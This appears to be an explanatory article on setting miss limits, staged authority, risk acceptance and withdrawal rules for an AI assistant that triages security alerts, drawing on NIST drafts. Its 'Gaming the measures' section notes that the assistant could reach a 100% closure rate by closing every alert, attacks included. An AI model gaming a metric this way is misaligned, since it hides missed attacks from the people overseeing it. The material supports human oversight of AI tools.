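Unlike a website, which can make up for 20 minutes of downtime by staying up for the rest of the month, a team can't make up for a breach by catching the next nine attacks. Four misses in 150 is a rate of about 2.7%, and at that rate the team would miss six real high alerts in a quarter. All six might do no harm, or the first might cost as much as the attack on Capita.

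The team also can't tell how much of the miss budget it has used, because real misses are rarely discovered. It can estimate the miss rate with staged attacks, but an estimate of 1% doesn't rule out a real disaster that began yesterday. Unlike random faults, attackers may also look for the kind of alert the assistant closes and exploit it repeatedly.

Two habits from reliability engineering could therefore do harm. One is using up whatever remains of the error budget. The team should not raise the threshold just because the assistant missed none of its 150 staged high alerts. The other is freezing all changes once the error budget is exceeded, because an assistant that isn't updated gets worse as attackers and company software change. The team should instead stop extending the assistant's authority but keep repairing it.

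### A surge that breaches two limits

Suppose an update to a backup program makes one medium-class rule fire 1,000 extra times a day. All the new alerts are harmless, but they look slightly odd, and the assistant escalates 10% of them. The load jumps from 88 to 188 a day, twice the limit.

Analysts take critical and high alerts first, which leaves time for only 40% of the medium ones. The rest go unread and count as misses, so the team now misses about 62% of medium attack alerts, against a limit of 10%. The planned responses to misses and overload conflict, because withdrawing the assistant's authority to close alerts after a miss would send people more alerts, while the response to overload is to send them fewer.

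The table compares the options, assuming that analysts open medium alerts in order of arrival and that a tenth of medium attack alerts come from the noisy rule.

| Option | Alerts for people per day | Medium attack alerts missed per day | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 188 | 3.1 | |
| Stop the assistant closing this rule's alerts | About 1,090 | 4.7 | At once |
| Raise the threshold for all medium alerts | 94 | 0.65 | At once |
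| Raise the threshold for this rule's alerts only | 94 | 0.36 | At once |
| Add staff | 188 | 0.23 | Months |
| Repair the rule | 88 | 0.23 | A day or two |

Narrowing the assistant's authority is the worst choice here, although it would be right if the assistant had started to misjudge a manageable number of alerts. Adding staff would work, but the team would need to nearly double its capacity because of one backup program. Raising the threshold for all medium alerts meets the load limit but leaves the miss rate at 13%, still above the 10% limit, and no other single threshold for medium alerts can meet both limits.

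The best plan is for the team to raise the threshold for the noisy rule at once and repair the rule within two days. Until the repair, the team accepts about 0.13 extra misses a day, which amounts to roughly a one-in-four chance of one extra miss over the two days. A named person has to approve that risk.

When engineers repair the rule, an exception that is too broad hides attacks from the assistant and from every measure of its performance. The exception should cover only the signed backup program, on its own servers, during its scheduled hours. Engineers should then stage an attack that imitates the program to confirm that an alert still appears. They should also check whether someone caused the surge on purpose to bury a real alert.

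The team sets the order of precedence in advance to avoid arguing about it during a surge. The prohibitions always hold, and the limits for high alerts come next. The load limit follows, because an overloaded queue causes more misses than a higher threshold does. The limits for medium and low misses come last and may be exceeded, but only for a stated period.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, advise organisations to identify the leaders who approve and oversee defensive actions by AI. They also want a human to be responsible for what an AI system does. For the invented team, this could mean:

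| Decision | Who may make it | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Exceed a medium or low miss limit, or the load limit | Manager of the security centre | 3 days |
| Exceed a high miss limit or a time limit | Chief information security officer | 14 days |
| Change a prohibition or a cost ratio | The executive responsible for the systems at risk | Until the next yearly review |

The assistant's supplier can't accept risk on the company's behalf, and no one whose bonus depends on how many alerts the team closes should do so.

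Each acceptance records the limit, the expected number of extra misses, the reason, the person who signed it and an end date. When it expires, the original limit returns unless somebody signs again. The record belongs in the company's risk register, the list of known risks and their owners. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), another NIST draft, recommends using technology risk registers to inform the enterprise's overall risk profile, so that senior leaders can oversee those risks.

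The register should also include misses by people. If analysts overlook a tenth of the attack alerts they open, they miss about nine critical- and high-severity alerts a month, while the assistant misses 0.6. An executive who sees only the assistant's figure would approve spending in the wrong place.

### From silent trial to limited closure

The assistant shouldn't have full authority from the first day. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* suggests starting with notes and tags, comparing the results with how analysts would handle the same alerts, and allowing automatic closing only once the customer trusts the pattern. This order is sensible, but agreement with analysts is weak evidence about misses, so the invented team sets a measurable condition for each increase in authority.

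| Stage | What the assistant may do | Condition for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, at least 30 days | Records verdicts that nobody sees | It would have escalated at most 94 alerts a day, and it misses at most 12 of 200 past attack alerts in a replay |
| Advice, at least 90 days | Ranks alerts and recommends verdicts | The tests of medium misses and of analysts' response to wrong verdicts stay within their limits |
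| Closing low alerts, at least 30 days | Also closes low alerts from chosen rules | Reviewers find no attack and no unsupported claim in 300 audited closures |
| Closing medium alerts, at least 30 days | Also closes medium alerts | It has missed at most 2 of 210 staged high alerts |
| Full authority | Also closes high alerts, but never critical ones | |

Meeting the last condition would show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 3%. The test takes just over four months of staged attacks, so the team should start counting during the silent trial. An assistant that performs as planned would pass about 73% of the time, and if it fails, the team can test it again with a larger sample. Like the replay test, this condition is stricter than the one for losing authority, which allows four misses in 150.

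Caution also has a drawback, because during the silent trial analysts work through the old queue and leave 1,900 alerts a day unread. At the advice stage, the assistant's ranking determines which alerts people see, so most of the benefit and most of the risk begin there. Letting the assistant close alerts adds less risk than it seems to, but it makes errors harder to reverse. An alert that is only unread stays open and can move up the queue when new evidence arrives.

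Withdrawal should be quicker than promotion. Any analyst on shift may suspend automatic closing for a rule, a class or the whole assistant without asking permission. Only the person who accepted the risk may restore it, after the assistant has again met the condition for that stage on new data. Megas and colleagues similarly advise defining in advance what triggers a return to an earlier version of an AI component.

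The team treats a new model as a new assistant because AIDA's error rates depended heavily on the model behind it. Before switching, the team runs the new version silently beside the old one for 30 days and repeats the replay.

### Gaming the measures

A triage assistant can close more alerts, speed up the team's responses and shorten the queue while security gets worse, yet managers often judge it by these three measures.

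**Closure rate.** The invented assistant closes about 96% of alerts. It could reach 100% by closing the rest, including every attack.

**Mean time to respond.** Suppose the assistant closes an alert in 13 seconds and an escalated alert takes 1.9 hours from escalation to finished review. The average over all 2,000 alerts is about five minutes, even though attacks that reach people take nearly two hours. A noisy rule that adds 1,000 harmless alerts, all closed by the assistant, would cut the average to under three and a half minutes. The team should report times only for staged and confirmed attacks, and list the slowest tenth separately.

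Elastic uses the name AlertZero for an empty alert queue, by analogy with an empty email inbox. It says the queue won't always be at zero and that the aim is to keep it from determining how analysts spend their day. That is a reasonable aim for working conditions, but a queue also empties when an engineer narrows a detection rule or a server stops sending logs. Its length therefore measures security only when combined with log coverage and results on staged attacks.

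People can also game the failure conditions. Engineers can stage easy attacks, so a separate group should choose and vary the attacks. A manager can avoid reviews by reclassifying alerts from critical to high, so the executive who owns the systems should approve changes to the classification rules. An analyst can stop the clock by opening an alert without reading it. Recording when the analyst runs the first search after opening it would make this harder.

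### Investigating every alert by machine

Vendors argue that an assistant should do more than shorten the queue. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, the security company Prophet Security argues that teams with limited staff have had to sample alerts, and that an unread low-severity alert may be a real attack. Software can investigate every alert as it arrives, whatever its severity, and move the dangerous ones to the top of the queue. Engineers can also use the results to find rules that keep producing false positives and repair them using data instead of complaints.

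The strongest part of this case is the comparison with having no assistant, which would leave 95% of the invented team's alerts unread. Even a mediocre investigation may be better than none. Severity labels are also set before anyone has looked at the evidence, so a system that reads everything can correct them.

But a system that investigates every alert still has to decide to close most of them. Prophet Security says its accuracy is consistently above 98%, including for true positives. If 98% held separately for attacks and for harmless alerts, the invented team would get about 50 escalations a day and miss one attack alert every five days, a large improvement on its present assistant. If 98% were only the overall accuracy, the system could make 40 errors a day, and those could include missing all ten attack alerts. A buyer should ask how many attack alerts were tested and how many were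 missed. The promise of no waiting time covers only the machine's work, since escalated alerts still join a queue for people.

### How the specification relates to NIST guidance

NIST recommends tuning monitoring tools until false positives and false negatives reach acceptable levels, and leaves each organisation to decide what is acceptable. The limits above are one way to set those levels. NIST also says that most incident response policies contain performance measures and state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. A team can therefore add the specification to its existing policy instead of creating a separate one for AI.

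NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance first published in 2023, covers all kinds of AI systems and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a triage assistant, governing means deciding who grants authority and accepts risk, and mapping means describing the alerts, the classes and the harm a miss can do. Measuring means checking the assistant against the failure conditions, and managing means applying the responses and the rules for withdrawal. Megas and colleagues note that the framework is under revision.

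The Cyber AI Profile comes closest to the subject. It applies the structure of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to risks from AI without replacing existing frameworks (Farmer, 2026, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). One of its three parts covers using AI for defence, and much of its advice matches a part of the specification.

| Advice from Megas and colleagues | Matching part of the specification |
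|---|---|
| Measure precision, recall and how often people override the AI | Miss limits, load limit and the test with wrong verdicts |
| Check that fewer false positives don't come with missed detections | Load and miss limits, reviewed together |
| Block deployment if safety or quality drops | Conditions for promotion |
| Keep the AI's inputs, outputs and chains of decisions | Evidence before dismissal |
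| Switch automatically to a trusted model version when something goes wrong | Outage condition |

The first row needs the most work before a team can use it. The team can't calculate recall (one minus the miss rate) from ordinary records, and precision depends on the base rate. A low override rate may only mean that analysts have stopped checking.

The draft dates from December 2025 and may change. NIST is reviewing comments, according to the project's current page, *Cyber SI Profile*, which also lists three working sessions held in April and May 2026. The new name reflects the Trump administration's practice of calling AI "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

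NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists an update to SP 800-61 as future work. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A triage assistant that closes the alert for a real intrusion could fall under both, since its malfunction helps an ordinary attack succeed. The team would then have to investigate both the intruder's path and why the assistant closed the alert, and would need the stored evidence for every closure.

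Banks in the United States have a further reason to keep such records. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has issued a framework for examiners that covers permitted uses of AI, risk tiers, human control, resilience, performance monitoring and independent challenge. An examiner using it could ask who set the miss limits, who tested them and who signed off on the remaining risk.
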